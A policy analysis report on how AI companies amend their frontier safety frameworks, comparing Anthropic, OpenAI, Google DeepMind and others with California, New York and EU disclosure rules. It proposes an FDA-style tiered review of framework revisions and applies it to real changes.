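Anthropic can also change some of its safety practices without amending the RSP. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either follow that description or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Outsiders might therefore not learn that Anthropic had replaced a safeguard until several months later. The limit is firmer for the lower weapons threshold, where Anthropic may change the specifics but promises to keep its protections at least as robust.

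Anthropic lists its goals for better safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the wording of goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". For example, Anthropic completed one goal on October 6, 2026, and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19. This archive makes it harder to delete a goal unnoticed, but Anthropic decides which modifications are meaningful.

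### Other developers promise less about notice

Other large developers also review their frameworks regularly, but their amendment clauses are shorter. Companies revise these documents often, so the descriptions here apply to the versions dated below.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and includes a changelog in it, but the amendment clause sets no deadline for telling the public about changes.

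The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for updates at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It assigns decisions about dangerous models to internal councils but is much less clear about who must approve changes to the framework itself. The company explained that version's main changes in a blog post.

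Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff discuss possible improvements every six months, and the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before Microsoft adopts them. Microsoft publishes updates at the time of adoption "where appropriate", which the company decides for itself. Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, commits the company to reviewing it at least annually and updating it as necessary, but has no comparable rule on giving notice of updates.

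Anthropic's clause is the strictest of the five on timing because it has no such exception. But each company could amend its amendment clause by the same procedure it uses for the rest of its policy.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its rules on safety frameworks apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

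SB 53 makes a framework legally binding but leaves the developer free to rewrite it. The required justification is valuable because a company has to explain even unpopular changes. But an AI developer can follow its new framework for 30 days before telling anyone, whereas a drug company filing a CBE-30 has to give notice and then wait 30 days.

California sets an earlier deadline for information about the models themselves. According to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. If a developer weakens its framework on March 1 and releases a model under the weaker rules on March 5, the report is due by March 5, but the weakened framework is not due until March 31. The report might reveal the change, since a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework.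 SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, so it is risky to keep referring readers to the old text. But neither rule requires the developer to publish the new text before the release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it also appears to require developers to publish a material modification to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days. If so, a developer that already complies in California will have little more to do in New York when it changes its framework.

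The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires faster notice. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date. It must also give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, access to the updated text "within five business days" of confirming the update.

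The Code does more to inform the regulator than the public. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The deadline for sending the AI Office an update runs from when the company confirms the text, so the Office could receive the update before it takes effect if the company confirmed it early. The Code doesn't require this, and a company can confirm an update and apply it on the same day.

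### What counts as "material"

SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer has to decide whether a modification is material, at least until the state challenges its decision. The bill defines other terms in detail. A California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill lists exclusions from "catastrophic risk" and specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

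In securities law, a fact is generally material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic already uses a similar test for redactions. It considers a Risk Report "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in evaluating the overall risk. A change to a safety framework could likewise count as material if such a researcher would consider it important in judging how dangerous the developer's models are. This test would still leave hard cases, but the developer would have to consider the change from an outsider's point of view.

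The same revision can look minor or substantial depending on how closely one reads it. For example, Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as "mostly clarificatory", but added that its new definition of the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". FDA's rule for cleared devices also leaves "significantly" undefined, but companies can consult FDA's flowcharts and examples, whereas SB 53 came with no such guide.

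The 30-day duty applies to any material change, whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. A developer has the same deadline whether such a change adds a test or deletes one. This rule is simple, but it lacks the main advantage of FDA's labeling rule, which delays only changes that weaken a warning.

Small changes could also add up, as they did in the example of the monitor's alarm. Suppose a framework requires safety tests every three months, and the developer lengthens the interval by one month in each of three revisions. The developer might consider each revision immaterial, even though together they halve the frequency of testing. SB 53 does not specify whether the developer should compare a revision with the previous version or with the last one it published and justified. The EU Code partly avoids this problem because it requires a changelog entry for every update, however small.

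A duty to publish changes to a framework is also weaker when the framework is vague. If the framework requires only "appropriate testing", the developer can halve its tests without changing the text, so there may be nothing to publish. Christopher Downey of the FDA suspected drug companies of leaving details out of their applications for much the same reason.

### Two policies at one company

Anthropic has separate documents for its voluntary policy and its legal duties. It states in the RSP that it will address requirements that differ from the policy in other documents. For SB 53, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic released the framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California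 AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

A change to the RSP might therefore not trigger California's duty to publish a justification, unless it also changed the compliance framework. Anthropic publishes its RSP changes anyway, but under its own rule, which it could amend. Keeping the two documents separate has a reasonable purpose, which is to let a company promise more than the law requires. A company may be reluctant to make ambitious promises if every one becomes legally enforceable.

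The legal document may contain too little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized the compliance framework as a weaker alternative to the RSP, with no binding provisions on a company's internal use of its own models. Such provisions matter because a model may do much of its most sensitive work inside the company before the public can use it. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer governs internal use, but a description can be accurate without committing the company to much.

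Under SB 53, the developer writes the framework, and no one has to approve what it leaves out. A drug company can't narrow its duties by leaving things out, because FDA can reject a list of established conditions that is too short.

### Which tiers are empty

The table sorts these rules by when outsiders learn of a change. Public notice counts as notification in the notify-first tier, even though no regulator can stop the change.

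| Rule | Who approves the change | When outsiders learn of it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, text of the RSP | Board, after consulting the Trust | On or before the effective date | Notify-first |
| Anthropic, safeguards described in a Risk Report | No approver specified | Generally in the next Risk Report | Report-later |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Company leadership, with board oversight | No deadline | None |
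| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Not clearly specified | No deadline | None |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Notify-first, if Microsoft publishes |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Not clearly specified | No deadline | None |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Within 30 days after a material modification | Report-later |
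| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Apparently the same as California | Report-later |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | AI Office: within five business days of confirmation | Report-later |

Nothing currently falls in the prior-approval tier. The notify-first tier contains only voluntary promises, none of which includes a waiting period like the CBE-30's. All the legal duties fall in the report-later tier. They also apply to companies whose own frameworks set no reporting deadline, so a large developer covered by SB 53 cannot lawfully keep a material modification to the framework required by that law secret indefinitely.

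Reporting changes after they are made is less useful when a developer revises its policy often. Anthropic published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 at intervals of 27 days. A developer that worked at that pace and used all 30 days California allows for publication could replace a version before it had to publish it. It would still have to publish the earlier text and justification, but readers could be examining a policy that no longer applied.

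### Why a board's approval is not enough

Board approval makes senior people take responsibility for a change and prevents a product team from loosening a safeguard to meet a launch date. Similarly, a drug company's quality unit must approve manufacturing changes. But its approval does not substitute for the FDA's, because the unit works for the company that wants the change.

Directors have a similar conflict of interest, since they are responsible for the company's commercial success as well as its safety policy. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.7 trillion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, worried that being a public company would increase the pressure on Anthropic to keep its competitive advantage. His worry is a prediction and doesn't show that the board has approved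 a bad change, but it is a good reason not to count the board as an independent check.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent because its trustees have no financial stake in the company, but the board only has to consult it about changes to the RSP. The Trust has stronger powers over Risk Reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

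These powers come from the RSP itself. As the amendment clause is worded, the board could remove them after consulting the Trust, even if the Trust objected. FDA's rule for established conditions is stricter, because a company normally needs FDA's consent to loosen the list that FDA approved. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule without any new law by requiring the Trust's approval for changes that weaken the policy. This would strengthen the internal check, though the Trust would still be part of Anthropic's governance and not an outside regulator.

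Outside approval would also slow revisions. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP in the 134 days from February 24 to July 8, 2026, partly because it found the research threshold hard to define. FDA aims to review a major manufacturing change within four months. If every revision had needed a review that long, the first review would have taken most of those 134 days.

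## Sorting actual AI policy revisions into three tiers

Developers have published enough versions of their safety frameworks to try a tiered system on real changes. No law, regulator or developer sorts these changes by risk. The test below and the tiers it assigns are this report's own, but the test's questions come from FDA's drug and device rules.

### A test in five questions

A developer planning to revise its framework would ask these questions about each change:

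1. Is the clause on an agreed list of binding commitments? If not, the developer can report the change later.
2. Does the change tighten the clause, loosen it or only reword it? A tightening takes effect as soon as the developer gives notice. A rewording goes in a later report.
3. If the change loosens the clause, how much could it raise the risk of severe harm? A substantial increase needs prior approval, a moderate one needs notice and a 30-day wait, and a minimal one goes in a later report.
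4. Is a model close to triggering the clause? If so, a loosening moves up one tier.
5. How does the whole new text compare with the baseline? If the changes together loosen the framework more than any one does alone, the combined effect determines the tier for the whole revision.

No developer has agreed with an outside body on a list of binding commitments, so the examples count a clause as binding if it describes what the developer will do and an outsider with access could check whether it did. Unclear clauses also count as binding, just as a drug company must usually list a process setting that nobody has studied. Removing a clause from the list counts as loosening the policy, because otherwise a developer could relabel a promise as a goal in one version and delete it in the next without either change counting as a loosening.

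The fourth question has no close counterpart in the drug rules, because a change to a drug on sale affects patients as soon as they take it. A clause about dangerous models may have no effect for years, until a model reaches its threshold. If the developer loosens the clause early, there is time for objections, but loosening it in the month it starts to apply changes what the developer must do at once, when it gains most from the change.

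The baseline should be the last version that an outside reviewer approved. No such version exists, so the examples use the last full rewrite before each change.

### Eight changes

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the time it allowed between full rounds of safety tests, from three months to six. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the shorter schedule had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late. The change loosens a clause that anyone with the test dates could check. It could raise the risk moderately, since a model can improve for twice as long before anyone examines it, although better tests may partly offset this. Notice and a 30-day wait would therefore suit this change.

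The revision of May 14, 2025, changed only one footnote, on the scope of Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard, which describes how the company must protect certain models against theft. The standard already excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards) than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the model.

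The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic called the revision minor. But Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that same month, so it narrowed the standard just as the standard first took effect. Under the fourth question, this moves the revision from a moderate loosening to one that needs prior approval.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops this commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic's main reason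 for the change was its argument against pausing on its own.

This loosening would need prior approval even if no dangerous model were expected soon, but Anthropic was already close to one threshold. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and this requirement. Anthropic explained that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. That explanation is honest about the timing, and the timing is the reason for outside review.

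Later revisions were smaller. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it may pause development even when the policy does not require it. Because the company was always free to pause, this is an editorial change that it could report later. On April 29, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic had previously chosen after consulting the Trust. This change tightens the policy, so it should take effect as soon as Anthropic gives notice.

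On May 26, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The change raised the level of AI ability needed to meet the threshold but lowered the level of damage. The old threshold covered AI that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new one covers AI that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists in making weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19.

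A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work on an exceptionally deadly weapon, without being able to replace the missing specialist, would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, would cross only the new one. The change partly loosens the clause because the new threshold excludes some dangerous models that the old one covered. In February, Anthropic had written that its models passed most quick biology tests and that it could no longer make a strong argument that the risks were low. This put its models close enough to the threshold for the change to require prior approval.

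OpenAI has made a comparable change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk. The April 2025 version sets out criteria for tracking a risk, such as whether it is plausible, measurable and severe, but contains no commitment to search for unknown ones. Removing the search loosens the framework by an uncertain amount, because nobody can say which risks it would have found. Notice and a 30-day wait therefore seem right for this clause.

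In September 2025, Google DeepMind weakened its promise to update safety cases in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under version 2.0, the company "will" update a safety case through adversarial testing and new analysis of threats, but under version 3.0 it "may" do so if monitoring after release shows a need. An outdated safety case could miss a moderate increase in risk, so this change would also need notice and a 30-day wait.

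| Revision | Old rule | New rule | Direction | Tier for the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Loosens | Notify-first, 30-day wait |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Workstream to find new kinds of risk | No such commitment | Loosens | Notify-first, 30-day wait |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes one narrow group of insiders | Excludes two much wider groups | Loosens | Prior approval |
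| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Company "will" update safety cases | Company "may" update them | Loosens | Notify-first, 30-day wait |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Loosens | Prior approval |
| Anthropic, April 2, 2026 | Freedom to pause left unstated | Freedom to pause stated | Rewords | Report-later |
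| Anthropic, April 29, 2026 | Trust consulted on outside reviewers | Trust approves them and can request reviews | Tightens | Notify-first, immediate |
| Anthropic, May 26, 2026 | Weapons threshold: significant help, damage far beyond COVID-19 | Replaces top specialists, damage like COVID-19 or worse | Both | Prior approval |

The fifth question changes two of these results. Besides lengthening the test interval, Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite removed several numerical rules about testing and turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and act autonomously into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more tests. It also made it easier for the company to loosen its own restrictions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second let the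 company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Together these changes would need prior approval, although the new interval alone would not.

Anthropic's changelog did not list the wider escape clause among that version's notable changes. Anyone who sorted the changes from that list would have missed perhaps the most important loosening. FDA requires a drug supplement to list every change it contains, and a rule for safety frameworks would need to require the same.

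Google DeepMind's revision also moves to a higher tier, because the full text of version 3.0 is looser than the sentence about safety cases suggests. It lets the company justify a release partly by comparing its risk with that of competitors' releases, and it removes a numerical example from the threshold for automated AI research.

### How often frameworks weaken

A study by Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI offers the most systematic evidence on weakening. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving a firm promise more credit than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

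Anthropic came first with 34 percent overall, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and Cohere, in last place, scored 8. The median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best practice on each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting each other's best practices.

These scores describe the frameworks at a single point in time. The evidence of weakening comes from a much smaller part of the study, because only Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised their frameworks while it was under way. Stelling and colleagues list five kinds of change that lowered Google DeepMind's scores. For instance, version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in governance, but version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The researchers found no clear justification for the weaker wording.

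The February 2025 version of xAI's safety policy committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July, had already exceeded the earlier thresholds for cyberattacks.

That would be a clear case for prior approval, except that the February text was a draft. xAI could argue that it had never adopted those thresholds and so had no baseline to weaken. A rule would have to settle whether a published draft counts as a baseline. It probably should if the developer has presented it to the public as evidence of its safety practices.

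Two companies are too few to show how common weakening is. The study's comparison tables list changes that lowered scores, so they do not show whether the same revisions also tightened anything. Some of the result also follows automatically from the scoring method, because changing "will" to "may" lowers a score whether or not the company changes its behavior. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying its public text. Their stronger point is that outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened when a developer gives no reasons for a change.

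### The case for flexibility

Anthropic makes the fullest argument for leaving developers free to revise. When it wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, and nobody knew exactly which tests would reveal a dangerous one. The company later found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. It supported a long laboratory trial to measure how much its models helped people with biological work, but the results were unclear. More powerful models were also available before such studies finished.

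Some promises may also be impossible to keep. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

A strict policy can even make a developer less candid. A company that would have to pause after crossing a threshold has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed one. Williams and Freund accept this argument. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, but write in a personal capacity.

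They disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. In their view, an honest statement of what Anthropic will do is better than a pledge it would not keep. They welcome the regular Risk Reports and note that Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. But they worry that dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their frameworks without becoming more open. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond.

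Williams and Freund consider the lost pledge less serious than some critics do, partly because the escape clause had always made it conditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, likewise points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had said it might. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance but argues that it broke promises people had relied on.

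The critics have the better argument about how to classify this change. Williams and Freund themselves say that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, the old policy therefore requires more than the new one. The change loosened the pledge, though the pledge may already have been weaker than many readers thought.

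The case for flexibility is strongest for tests, which go out of date quickly, and weaker for a company's promise about what it will do if it fails one. A prior-approval tier would not have prevented Anthropic from adopting version 3.0, but the company would have had to persuade someone else that its reasons were good before the pledge lapsed. Williams and Freund's change of mind suggests that it might have succeeded.

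### A rewrite that tightens and loosens

Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish Risk Reports that cover some models it uses only internally and to seek outside review in certain cases. But it dropped the pause pledge and moved a demanding security standard from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

Choosing a tier by adding up a revision's gains and losses is a poor way to decide whether anyone else needs to review it. The classifier would have to judge how much transparency makes up for how much lost restraint, and that judgment can change as one reads. Two specialists who studied the same document moved from a negative view of it to a more positive one.

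It is safer to classify each changed clause separately, then give linked clauses the tier of whichever one loosens the policy most. Unrelated changes that tighten the policy can go ahead, just as a device company can release an unrelated improvement while FDA reviews another change. For example, Anthropic could have started publishing Risk Reports in February 2026 and kept its old pledge until a reviewer decided on the new text.

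A developer might reply that it offered the reports only in exchange for dropping the pledge. In that case the changes are linked and should wait together. The drawback of this rule is that it gives developers an incentive to hold back improvements so they can trade them for looser commitments. The alternative is worse, because a developer could avoid review of any loosening by attaching a popular improvement to it.

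### A judgment in place of a number

Anthropic's first policy gave precise instructions for testing. For example, testers had to use 1 percent of a model's training computation to draw out its abilities and leave a sixfold safety margin, measured in computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In October 2024, the company replaced these with more general requirements, such as matching the effort a real attacker would make. It said that specific methods go out of date and that the science was not mature enough to support a precise margin. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

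The new requirement could be stricter than the old one, because testers now have to spend more than 1 percent if attackers do. But an outsider with the records can check whether a company spent 1 percent, whereas whether it spent "enough" is a matter of opinion. Google DeepMind made a similar change to its threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.0 gave the example of progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate, while version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

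Such a change should count as a loosening unless the developer keeps the old number as a minimum. Anthropic could have required testers to match a real attacker's effort and never to spend less than 1 percent. If the number has become useless or misleading, the developer can explain why when it asks for approval. Keeping a minimum can waste some effort on an outdated test, but it prevents a company from describing a cut in testing as better judgment.

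### A new test behind an old threshold

A developer can also make a threshold harder to reach without changing its wording. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards when a model completes at least half the tasks in a test of hacking skill. A new model completes 52 of the 100 tasks, so the safeguards apply. The developer then removes 20 tasks that it considers too easy, all of which the model had completed. The model's score is now 32 out of 80, or 40 percent, and the safeguards no longer apply.

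| | Tasks completed | Tasks in test | Score | Safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 52 | 100 | 52% | Yes |
| New test | 32 | 80 | 40% | No |

The developer may have had a good reason, since easy tasks are a poor measure of dangerous ability, but it should then lower the passing score to match. It can check the new score by running both tests on the same models, as a drug company compares material from before and after a manufacturing change. If the new test flags every model that the old one flagged, the developer can report the replacement later. If it misses one, the replacement loosens the threshold, and because a model is right at the trigger in this case, the change would need prior approval.

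Real cases are harder to sort. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomous ability without first amending its policy, which could be read as requiring an amendment. It believed the new test was better. Anthropic has also argued that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one in advance. Requiring outside approval for every new test would be even slower, which is a good reason to reserve it for replacements that allow a model to pass.

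### An urgent repair

Suppose a developer discovers that a widely shared jailbreak defeats its filter for questions about biological weapons. It should install a better filter the same day, and no tier would delay this, because a change that tightens safeguards takes effect as soon as the developer gives notice. In most cases the developer would not have to amend its framework, since a promise to provide some protection rarely prevents a company from providing more.

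An urgent repair is harder to handle when it removes an existing safeguard. The new filter may miss some requests that the old one caught. The developer could run both filters until a reviewer approves the switch, though users would get slower answers. If the two filters can't run together, the developer could block the affected type of question in the meantime. A drug company faces a similar choice when it cannot sell a changed product before approval.

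Sometimes neither option works. For example, a monitoring system might be leaking users' private messages, so that every hour of waiting harms people, but switching it off leaves the model unwatched. An emergency exception could let the developer act immediately if it gave notice the same day, explained what it had switched off, and restored the safeguard or applied for approval within a fixed period, such as 14 days. The exception should lapse automatically. Anthropic's policy already distinguishes temporary changes from lasting ones, but without a deadline a temporary change can last for months.

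Competitive pressure should not qualify as an emergency. A developer that wants to loosen a safeguard because a rival has released a better model loses sales by waiting, but the delay does not reduce safety. If the developer argues, as Anthropic does, that falling behind would itself make the world less safe, a reviewer needs time to examine that argument.

### Where careful classifiers would disagree

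Two people applying these questions would probably agree about the pause pledge, the Trust's new powers and a corrected typo, but they might disagree about the May 2025 footnote. One could accept Anthropic's argument that theft by insiders added little risk and place the change in the report-later tier. Under the fourth question, it would then move up to notify-first. The other could point out that a stolen model has no filters and ask for prior approval.

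Clarifications are even harder to place. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the research threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In April it confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a model could have crossed the threshold earlier under the reading that Anthropic ruled out. Someone who sorts revisions by what the company meant would call this one editorial, while someone who sorts them by what an outsider could reasonably have expected would call it a loosening.

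In July, Anthropic also clarified that AI progress crosses the threshold only if it speeds up compared with the past, not just compared with what would have happened without AI's help. Suppose progress has been running at a ninefold gain each year and would have slowed to threefold, but AI's help keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

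The explanation is plausible, but a reader who knew only the version in force before February would see how far the threshold had moved. The lowest research threshold used to be a model that could do the work of one entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. By July, it was models that could replace the company's entire research staff, or a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Each revision after February looks like a clarification when compared with the one before it. Anthropic collects recent policy changes in its Risk Reports, which makes them easier to follow. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers them under five headings, but it lists changes since the last report and does not compare the current policy with the baseline.

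One solution is to send every doubtful case to the higher tier. This would catch more revisions that loosen a policy in disguise, but it would also put most of Anthropic's recent revisions in that tier. Of the five versions Anthropic issued between February and July 2026, only the one that strengthened the Trust would clearly stay out of it. With a four-month review like FDA's, the July threshold would have taken effect around November 8, two days before Anthropic reportedly disclosed that its models had crossed it. A slightly slower review would have left the company applying a definition it already considered faulty.

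A rule that treats every doubtful revision as serious also discourages clear writing. If Anthropic had needed a four-month review to explain what it meant by doubling progress, it might have left the text ambiguous and settled the meaning privately.

When classifiers disagree about which tier a revision belongs in, the choice should depend on what they disagree about. If they disagree about whether the change loosens a clause at all, or whether a model is close to triggering it, the higher tier makes sense, at least for clauses that restrict what the developer may train or release, because these are the questions where the developer's own interest is most likely to influence its answer. If they agree on the direction of the change but not on the size of its effect, notice and a 30-day wait should usually be enough. As with a CBE-30, the developer's first classification would not have to be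 right. The developer could publish a genuine clarification quickly, and a reviewer could still stop a loosening that the developer had called minor.

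## Who would approve, receive and check the filings

A tiered system works only if someone outside the company can refuse a change, object to it in time, or inspect the records afterwards. FDA does all of this for drugs. For AI safety frameworks, the work would fall to several bodies. Most of them are new, and few of those outside the company can stop a change.

### Prior approval: who could refuse a change

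Prior approval requires a reviewer with the power to refuse a change, a baseline that the reviewer has already accepted, and a penalty large enough to make the company wait for an answer. No outside body has approved any AI developer's framework, so a reviewer would first have to approve whole frameworks, which is a bigger job than judging amendments.

A government licensing body would be the closest equivalent to FDA. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one for developers of advanced AI, but the United States still has no such body. Researchers disagree about how well FDA's model would fit. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers of the most capable models should have to prove them safe before release. It wanted regulators, funded by mandatory fees, to examine the safety evidence themselves and to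 keep evaluating and auditing models throughout their life cycle.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They warned that simply copying drug approval would suit advanced AI badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, risks can spread from one system to others, and many different actors build and modify a model. They recommended first learning from lighter regulation and better testing.

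Both works concern AI models, not the policies that govern them. Some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections are weaker when applied to policy changes, because a framework has one author and a fixed text. But uncertainty about harm remains a serious problem, because a reviewer cannot calculate how much danger a looser threshold adds.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers of any existing candidate. The European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

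However, the Act does not require a developer to wait for the AI Office before amending its framework, and loosening a framework is not in itself a violation. Before acting, the Commission would have to find that the developer was no longer meeting its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. It could then limit the damage, much as FDA can stop distribution after disapproving a CBE-0. To give the Office the power of prior approval, the EU would need a rule that keeps the old text in force until the Office accepts the new one.

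Illinois enacted a law on advanced AI in July 2026 that includes something resembling a license. Under the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state from January 1, 2027. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, owners and contacts. The bill doesn't make filing depend on the quality of the company's framework, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

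Company boards and trusts can already withhold approval in some cases. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, found this encouraging but noted that few details are public, and still doubted that the nonprofit was overseeing the company independently enough. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can block some Risk Reports but not changes to the company's safety policy.

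These bodies have no outside penalty to enforce their decisions, but state law might provide one. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could write into its legally required framework that any loosening, including of this rule, needs its trust's consent. If the board then loosened the framework without that consent, the state could argue that the company had violated it. No court has tested this argument, and $1 million is a small sum for such a company.

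### Notify-first: who could object in time

A waiting period protects the public only if someone reads the notice and can stop the change before the period ends. The AI Office could read the notice in time if the EU Code required developers to send an updated framework 30 days before it took effect, instead of within five business days after confirming it. The Office would also need authority to suspend the change.

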